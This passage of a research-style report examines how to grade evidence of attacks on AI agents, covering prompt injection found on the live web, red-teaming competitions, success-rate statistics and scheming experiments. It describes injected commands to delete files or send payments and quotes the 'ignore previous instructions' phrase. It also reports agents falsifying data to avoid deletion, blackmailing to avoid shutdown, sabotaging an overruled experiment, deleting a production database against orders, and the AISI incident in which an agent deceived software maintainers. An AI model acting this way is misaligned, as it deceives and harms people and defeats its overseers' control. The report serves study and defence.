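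A flaw's absence from a list is also weak evidence that it hasn't been exploited. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable computers as decoys and saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalog.

### Two meanings of "realized"

ATLAS and the Agent Incident Registry use the word "realized" differently. In ATLAS, it means that a threat actor used the technique in a real incident, while Kumar and colleagues use it in the registry only when a real party suffered a consequence.

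Suppose a criminal emails a hidden instruction to a company's purchasing agent, and the agent ignores it. Under ATLAS, a rater who counts the attempt as an incident would mark the technique as Realized. The registry would list the attempt as an attack in the wild with no realized harm, as it does for 18 other events.

One research demonstration in the registry ran code on the computers of 16 users who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues count this as realized harm because it affected real people, but under the ATLAS definitions it would be Demonstrated, because researchers carried it out, not a threat actor.

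It is clearer to avoid the word and make two separate statements, one about observed exploitation and one about realized harm.

### EchoLeak on each scale

EchoLeak shows how much the choice of scale matters. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send private data to an outsider. The user did not have to click on anything in the email, but did have to be using Copilot, because the assistant retrieved the email while handling an ordinary request.

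The title of a paper about the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit. The product was in commercial use, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer and coded the event as "demonstrated". The table applies each scale to that evidence.

| Scale | Result for EchoLeak | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS definitions | Demonstrated, on a commercial product | An attacker's use of it in a real incident |
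| Agent Incident Registry | Demonstrated, with no documented customer harm | A documented loss |
| CVSS 4.0 | Proof-of-Concept if working exploit code is public, otherwise Unreported | A reported attempt or an attack toolkit |
| SSVC | Public PoC if there is a public PoC or the rater considers the method well known, otherwise None | Shared, reliable evidence of real attacks |
| KEV catalog | Not eligible on the evidence of a demonstration alone | Reliable evidence of an attempt, if the other two entry conditions are met |
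| EPSS | A probability of observed exploitation in the next 30 days | Each day's new score |
| LEV | A minimum probability of observed exploitation so far | Each new score above zero, which raises it |

These results are compatible. An article that calls EchoLeak "real-world" and one that calls it "only a demonstration" may be describing the same facts. The first may mean that the attack worked on a real product, and the second that researchers carried it out.

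Someone may have tried the attack even though no harm is documented, because a malicious email that failed would have caused no loss for the registry to record. Finding out would require searching email and Copilot logs for messages built in the same way. The result would affect the ATLAS, CVSS, SSVC and KEV grades, but not necessarily the registry's.

### Prompt injection on the live web

There is now evidence from outside the laboratory for prompt injection in web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search covered 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They then checked the matches by grouping and manual review.

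More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million pages, and came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

Most of these were not attacks in the usual sense. Website operators themselves had placed about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. The most common template was an instruction for an AI system to return random numbers. In the whole collection, around 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation.

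Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, instructions for summarizing a page, and efforts to make assistants recommend a business. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some contained commands for the user's AI assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

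Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The figure is evidence that malicious injections are increasing, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its monitoring data and described a dozen cases in March 2026. One page had a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another had an instruction for the reader's AI system to delete its database. Unit 42 had also found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The advertisement is better evidence of criminal intent than a prank on a personal website, because the page was already part of a fraud.

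Unit 42 concluded that attackers were "actively" weaponizing prompt injection, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad-checking agent. It also based its severity ratings on what the attacker wanted, because it had limited information about which methods succeed. The order to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent ever read it.

Some evidence shows that injections from real pages can work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Across 5,200 runs, the models followed the injection about 1.6% of the time, rising to 8% for small models that received the page as plain text. The models had no tools, so these runs show that a model can follow an injected instruction but not that an agent would take a harmful action.

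The security company Zscaler came closer to a full attack. Its researchers sent their own test agent to real malicious websites, running it on 26 different models in turn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. With four of the models, the agent made a fraudulent payment inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The test shows that the sites could cause a loss, but not that anyone had lost money to them.

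The web studies show that people are planting prompt injections and that some of them intend theft or destruction. None of the studies documents a successful attack on an agent in ordinary use. It is debatable whether a planted page counts as an attempted attack, because CISA's definition requires the attacker's code to reach a target system, and a page that no agent has visited has not done so.

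These searches were also poorly suited to finding successful attacks. An archive can preserve the malicious page, but the agent's response would be in the logs of its user or developer. Common Crawl omits most social media and pages behind a login, and a site can show its injection only to AI agents and show the archive a harmless page. Searches for known phrases miss unusual wording and most injections in other languages. The counts are therefore minimums, and the lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that there were none.

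Researchers disagree about how organized the activity is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across websites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but many of those were website operators' notices. Simple copying could explain much of the reuse.

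### Where the scales break down

An ATLAS level applies to a technique, not a particular agent. If a criminal uses a technique against one company's coding agent, ATLAS lists the technique as Realized, even though other agents may resist it. In Zscaler's test, only four of the 26 models made the payment. A CVE is narrower because it names a product, but the model behind that product may change. A useful grade for an agent therefore has to include the model version, permissions and defences at the time.

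Grades also don't expire. Mell and Spring point out that a flaw on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities typically stays there permanently, and a LEV probability never falls. But Empirical Security describes flaws that attackers exploit one week, leave alone for months and then exploit again without warning. In its guide to SSVC, CISA advises analysts to date every judgment about exploitation. For agents, it would help to give the dates of the last known attack and the last time anyone checked for one.

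A company can infer little about its own chance of being attacked from even a well-supported grade of "exploited", because the top grades don't measure how often attacks happen. One failed attack on a honeypot can satisfy CISA's exploitation test as fully as a campaign against thousands of companies. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited CVEs never appear in more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organization in ten.

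Failures without an attacker do not fit these scales. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Because there was no attacker and no exploit to publish, a rater using the CVSS scale would have to choose Unreported, the lowest value, even though a customer lost data.

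The Agent Incident Registry avoids this problem by recording how an event came to light separately from whether it harmed anyone. The Replit deletion is a safety failure with realized harm, but it would have been one without realized harm if a backup system had stopped the command. Raters could place any failure of this kind on a similar scale: seen only in tests, seen in ordinary use, or seen in ordinary use with documented harm.

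## What a laboratory result establishes

A grade such as Feasible or Demonstrated is justified only if the demonstration behind it is sound. Laboratory results are easier to check than most evidence about agents, because researchers can choose the conditions, repeat the test and keep complete records. A sound test establishes that a particular agent failed under particular conditions, and roughly how often, but not whether it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

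### What researchers need to record

In conventional security testing, a strong finding specifies the vulnerable condition, the attacker's capabilities, the steps of the attack, the resulting state of the system and the conditions for success. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this detail matters more for AI systems, because a model may respond differently to the same input. The paper also calls for reports to state how often the attack succeeded and where it stopped working.

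For a test of an agent, the record should include:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
- the developer's standing instructions, the user's task and the attacker's text, which researchers may have to share privately
- the agent's tools and permissions, and any defences that were active
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and whether the model reasons before it answers
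- the number of runs, including failed and discarded ones
- the full log of each run, with the verdict on whether the attack succeeded

Even one setting can change the result. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same 2,449 attacks on two versions of the model Kimi K2. About 30% succeeded against the version that reasons first and 35% against the version that does not.

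A success rate doesn't show why an attack succeeded or failed, so full logs matter. If an attack fails in all 50 runs, the agent may have recognised the planted instruction each time. Or it may have crashed early or never opened the file containing the instruction, in which case the test provides no evidence about its resistance. Evaluators can distinguish these cases through log analysis, which means examining the full transcripts as well as the final scores.

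Other researchers can also use logs to recalculate a result under a different definition of success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. Without very detailed logs, these problems often cannot be corrected later.

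### Rerunning a test and reproducing a finding

Rerunning an experiment with the original code, prompts and model can show that the first result was a fluke or that the published code does not produce the published numbers, but it repeats any mistake in the design. In an independent reproduction, another team builds its own test of the same claim. If the results agree, the evidence is stronger than a matching rerun would provide, because the finding does not depend on one team's environment or scoring. Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently, so a reader has to check what the second team changed.

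Even exact reruns can fail. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once in a public competition. Many failed against the model they had originally broken, though for the Claude and GPT models, half or more worked again. Some decline is expected in any collection of past successes, because an attack that works one time in ten can be included after a lucky try. A failed rerun does not refute the log of the original success, but it counts against a claim that the attack is reliable.

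Chouldechova and colleagues show how a new experiment can confirm a result and change its explanation. Huang and colleagues had reported that certain settings for choosing the next word made Llama 2 chat models more vulnerable. Chouldechova's team took the same 100 harmful requests and collected 49 responses to each one under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one harmful response among the 49 rose much more. The models were vulnerable, but mostly because Huang's team had sampled many varied responses and counted the most harmful one. Rerunning the original code would probably have reproduced the original numbers without changing the explanation.

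### How much a count can show

Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction in 3 of 20 runs. The observed rate is 15%, but the true rate, which researchers would find if they could repeat the test indefinitely, may be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. For k successes in n runs, one standard method, the Wilson interval, is:

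(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is k/n and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 20 runs, the interval is 5% to 36%. For 30 in 200 it is 11% to 21%, and for 150 in 1,000 it is 13% to 17%. Halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

When an attack never succeeds in n runs, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its true success rate. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. An agent that resists the attack in all 300 runs could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

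The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate. That is a good result, but an attacker who can try many times could still succeed.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the repeats add no information, and the researchers have 30 trials instead of 300. The upper limit is then about 10%.

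Large experiments have the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about the interval you would calculate by treating every attempt as an independent trial. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and people reused attacks that had worked. A second competition with different entrants could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

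The rule of three also covers only attacks like those in the test, so even many failed attempts by amateurs don't limit how often an expert could succeed. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, which would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but he warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

### The effect of repeated attempts

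An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 2% per attempt, that chance reaches 87% after 100 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance becomes 98% over 392 attempts.

The formula tends to overstate the danger when p is an average over different tasks. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results for three models. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are Anthropic's results, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

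| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The gap probably exists because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. The average is 2%, but after 100 attempts per task the attacker has broken only 49% of the tasks, instead of the 87% expected if every task had a 2% rate. Repeating an attack helps little on tasks where the agent is strong. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Researchers should therefore measure success at several attempt limits instead of calculating it from the one-attempt rate.

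### Errors in judging success

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack worked. This judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate that researchers report is, on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

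Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity grades 10,000 attacks, of which 1% truly succeed. The judge flags 95 of the 100 real successes and 3% of the 9,900 failures, or 297. The reported success rate is therefore 392 in 10,000, or about 3.9%, and about three in four of the flags are false. This happens even with a reasonably accurate judge because real successes are so rare.

Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true rate, but when that rate is low, a small mistake in the assumed error rates can change the estimate substantially. With the right error rates, a reported 3.92% converts back to 1%. If the researchers believed that the judge wrongly flags 3.5% of failures instead of 3%, their estimate would be less than 0.5%.

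Judge error can also make equally safe systems look different. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against two systems half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes for one system and misses more successes for the other, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case, a study in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models.

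One remedy is to have several judges review every apparent success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) required at least four of five judge models to agree. The study's first version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges, so anyone comparing the two versions has to account for the stricter rule. Reviewing only the apparent successes removes false positives but cannot recover successes that the first judge missed. Judges may also make the same mistakes, in which case five of them are less independent than they seem.

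Researchers can often check an agent's actions directly. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action the attacker was supposed to cause. In most scenarios, a language model then scored whether the agent's final message hid the attack from the user. An attack usually had to pass both checks to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the published success rate is 8.5% because the agent revealed the attack in nearly half of those cases. A company worried about deleted files would care more about the 16% figure.

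### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

Siddik collected success rates, ranging from 24% to 98%, for attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads or in its memory. The lowest rate comes from the InjecAgent test suite, with an agent running GPT-4. The highest comes from a study called GhostWriter and is the share of attempts in which the attacker's text got into the agent's memory. The attack went on to affect the agent's actions in 60% of cases. Siddik attributes the spread to differences in the agents, the route of attack and whether defences were on, but part of it also comes from counting different stages of an attack.

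Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is measured accurately. Studies often fail the first condition because they allow different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an older one, but their method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older method got one. Chouldechova's team also sent each harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

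The attackers' goals also vary in seriousness. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included ten about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A high success rate on such requests is not much of a safety failure. Tests of agents can also mix trivial and serious goals, as CAISI's five malicious tasks did.

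An agent's environment can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Finally, some tests use a fixed list of attacks and others let the attacker adapt. A model can do well on a fixed list because its developer has trained it on similar attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code in which no attack succeeded across 72 scenarios run ten times each. An outside researcher's tailored attack later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. Both results can be accurate, because the first concerns the attacks on the list and the second concerns one attack designed for that product.

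Comparisons within a single test are safer, as long as the tasks, attempt limit and judge are the same for every model. Even then, researchers should check the judge's error rate separately for each model.

### The 2025 red-teaming competition

The largest early body of evidence on attacks against agents comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its design. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their stated rules. The organizers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records, and ran them on 22 anonymized models. Participants could attack an agent in direct conversation or plant instructions in material it would read.

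Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The success rate varies greatly depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successes out of all attempts | about 3.4% |
| Successes out of all user sessions | 12.7% |
| The same, for direct attacks only | 5.7% |
| The same, for planted instructions only | 27.1% |
| Scenarios broken by one attack from a selected set | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
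| Scenarios broken within 10 to 100 attacks from that set | nearly 100% for most models |

The last two rows come from a benchmark of 4,700 attacks that the researchers selected from the successful entries. Those rates are high partly because the attacks had already worked on at least one model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk about the competition, gives another figure of one violation in every 25 chats, while the totals in the paper work out at one in 29.

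The competition is very strong evidence that the agents of early 2025 were vulnerable. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario, so no plausible amount of judge error could overturn that conclusion. The exact rates are less certain. Automated judges made the initial decisions, and human experts were available for appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal only when a judge rejected their attack, so appeals would mostly have corrected missed successes, not wrongly accepted attacks. However, the researchers applied a stricter judge when they chose attacks for the benchmark.

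The number of attempts also does little to show how widely the result applies, since all 1.8 million took place in the same 44 scenarios. The attempts came from people working for prizes with instant feedback, unlike the traffic that a deployed agent receives. A company therefore cannot estimate how many attacks will succeed by multiplying 3.4% by its number of daily users.

### Recording refutations as well as successes

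A competition collects attacks that work but does not test explanations of why they work. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) automates such tests with a team of AI agents. Before designing an attack, the system writes down why it expects the target agent to fail, what condition the failure depends on, and what observation would refute the explanation. After the run, one of the system's agents compares the log with this hypothesis and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. Fixing the hypothesis in advance prevents the system from inventing a reason after an attack has succeeded.

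The researchers applied this to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models on three test suites. An explanation entered the final collection if it had at least three confirmations, at least one of which was a successful attack, and scored 0.6 or more on the formula (confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2). An explanation with three confirmations could therefore qualify with one refutation (a score of 0.67) but not with two (0.57).

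The collection contains 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues call vulnerability concepts. Together they have 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications, so 13% of the conclusive tests were falsifications. That share probably makes the explanations look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out inconclusive tests and the collection excludes explanations that failed too often. The verdicts also come from a language model, so they are subject to judge error.

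The record for each concept is still useful because it shows how much the concept has been tested. One concept, that an agent may accept a claim of ownership in place of proof of permission, has eight confirmations and no falsifications. Even if those were eight independent tests, the true share of refutations could be as high as 31%.

Testing the explanations on tasks that played no part in finding them is a better check. Mao and colleagues froze the collection and allowed one attack on each unseen task. On average, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method. Success rates ranged from 9% to 91% across the 18 combinations of agent, model and test suite, and some of these rates are imprecise. For example, the 9% is based on 5 successes in 56 tasks and has a 95% interval of 4% to 19%.

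The comparison with rival methods also needs care, because Mao and colleagues designed their attacks with more capable models than they used for the rival methods. They reran part of the experiment using the same attacking model for their method and four of the rivals. Against one target model, their method had originally led the best of those four by between 7 and 16 points on the three test suites. In the rerun, it tied on one suite and led by 1 and 11 points on the others. Much of the original advantage on those suites therefore came from the stronger attacking model.

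The experiment gives a good reason to distrust success rates from the search phase. In one setting, the researchers removed the component that audits the hypotheses. Success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on unseen tasks fell by 17.8 points.

### Results on newer models

Gray Swan's follow-up competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, tested 13 newer models on planted instructions. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of those, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that participants broke every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are lower than most rates from the 2025 competition, but attackers in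 the follow-up usually also had to hide the attack from the user, so the difference does not measure progress.

The models' ranking is better supported than the rates. Model names were anonymous, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments. They describe them as an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack.

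That bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the competition's environment, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

Developers have since reported much lower rates on newer models. In Anthropic's July 2026 results, as Schneier quotes them, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust yet on the same benchmark. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced the one from the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost stopped failing it. Anthropic helped develop the new benchmark, and Gray Swan gave developers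 the competition attacks on their own models to help improve those models. The gains are probably real, but it is unclear how far they extend to other kinds of attack.

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Anthropic's results, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most robust of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, planted instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

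According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of planted instructions. The failure rate of about 2.9% looks like an improvement on 3.77%, provided that OpenAI had not changed the test in between. Other models may now resist every attack in most existing tests. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If the claim is right, zero successful attacks on the other benchmarks can no longer distinguish a secure model from one with weaknesses that the available attacks happen to miss.

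## Whether laboratory results carry over to ordinary use

A company that reads about a sound experiment still has to judge whether its own agents would behave the same way. This depends on the experiment's external validity, which is how far its results hold outside the conditions in which researchers obtained them. Every test differs from ordinary use somehow, so calling one "unrealistic" is not enough to show that its results don't carry over. It is more useful to list the differences, work out which way each could bias the results, and change them one at a time.

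In the table, "upward" means that the test makes the failure look more common than it is in ordinary use.

| Difference | Likely bias | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt urges the agent to pursue a goal at all costs | Upward | Remove the wording, or use wording from real products |
| The harmful act is the only effective way to reach the goal | Upward | Add an honest way out, such as asking a manager |
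| Safeguards are off | Upward for harm that gets through | Rerun with them on, and count attempts and completed actions separately |
| The agent has different tools or permissions | Either way | Add and remove them one at a time |
| The task is harder | Upward if no legitimate solution exists, downward if obstacles also block the harmful route | Make the task solvable, then remove the obstacles |
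| The agent suspects a test | Downward if it behaves better under examination, upward if it treats the consequences as unreal | Compare signs of suspicion in tests and real use, then vary the cues |

### Prompts, incentives and tools

Experiments on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal against its user's wishes, show how much these details matter. In 2026, AI safety researchers gave agents chances to scheme in four realistic settings, for instance to avoid being deleted. They ran most versions 100 times.

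Without special encouragement, the agents almost never schemed, even when the incentives were strongest. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in three runs of a budgeting task. The agent identified its own deletion as the cheapest option and falsified the data in its summary for the user.

The researchers then added prompt text from earlier tests that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue goals. Gemini's scheming rate in the budgeting task rose from 3% to 91%. Most text from commercial agents had little effect, but one passage from the Comet browser raised the rate to 59%. The researchers had moved that passage into a different agent with a different task, so 59% is not the rate for Comet itself. They used the 59% setup to test the effect of other changes.

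| Change to the 59% version | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| Remove the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Remove all tools | 63% |
| Remove the threat of deletion | 3% |
| Make the agent's analysis one input among many | 7% |
| Set all the incentives to low | 1% |

Scheming fell from 59% to 7%, with 100 runs in each condition. The 95% intervals are about 49% to 68% and 3% to 14%, so chance cannot explain the drop. But removing all the tools brought the scheming back, so the result does not mean that fewer tools make an agent safer. Two other models schemed less when they had tools. Telling the agent that the user would review the spreadsheet sometimes increased scheming, apparently because it drew the agent's attention to the chance to edit the file first.

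The near-zero baseline is good evidence that these models do not commonly scheme in such tasks, but much weaker evidence about agents with a slightly different prompt or set of tools. *SchemeArena* (2026), another test suite, reports higher scheming rates, from 22% to 32% across models, and found that giving the agent an explicit long-term goal was the main cause. A rate from either study should therefore be reported with the prompt and scenario that produced it.

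### The dispute over staged scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments in which models from several developers blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Researchers have since argued about what such staged tests can establish.

Summerfield and colleagues warn against anecdotes and object that researchers who study scheming attribute human traits to AI systems too readily and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. All three objections apply to a transcript of blackmail. A single transcript is an anecdote, the word "blackmail" suggests a human motive, and without a theory it is unclear what result would count as evidence against scheming.

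The usual defence of artificial tests is that they only need to show that a failure can happen. If someone claims that no current model would ever blackmail a user, a single genuine example refutes the claim, however artificial the setting. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail research, defends staged cases as early warnings. Once researchers have found a concrete failure, developers can measure it and build safeguards before they give agents more authority.

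The main example is set in a fictional research project at Google DeepMind, where the project lead has overruled the agent's objection to an experiment and restricted its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs (95% interval 34% to 74%). In eight more runs, it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

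The setting did not force the agent to hide anything, since other models complied or interfered openly. But the researchers found the scenario by deliberately searching for failures, and they refined it against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The 55% rate therefore partly reflects that search. A low rate for another model might only mean that nobody has found a scenario in which it fails. Lynch and colleagues warn about both problems and advise against ranking models by these rates.

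*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes Google DeepMind tests that used real code instead of a fictional project. The tests placed opportunities to scheme in coding tasks inside Google's codebases for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. These prompts were also the usual reason that a model suspected a test, so such a prompt can bias results both by provoking scheming and by making the model suspect that it is being tested.

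A staged case can serve as an existence proof of what a model can do, but it doesn't show what the model tends to do. Lynch and colleagues accept much of this, saying that a staged case's relevance depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, a test produced deception aimed at real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. Agents had to break into the network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

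In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found a public software project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the code and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. After someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the technical report, covering about 34 hours.

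The agent also emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted instructions for other people's coding agents. One member of the public, suspicious of the malicious code, ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents had not escaped from their test environment. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block misuse.

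Three other conditions probably made the behaviour more likely:

- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people.
- The prompt may have encouraged persistence. A reader's comment below Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a line from the technical report's appendix that told agents to try other methods if the first one failed.

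The faulty prompts do not fully explain the conduct, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Many commercial agents have internet access, so that part of the test is less unusual than it sounds. A clearer difference from ordinary use is that the classifiers were off, so the test measured what the models would attempt, not how much would have got past the safeguards on a public product.

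### Why 9 in 43 is not a reliable rate

Several of the 19 actions came from the same run, so failures in the 122 trials should be counted by run rather than by action. If GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one of the ten affected runs, Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that figure. Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

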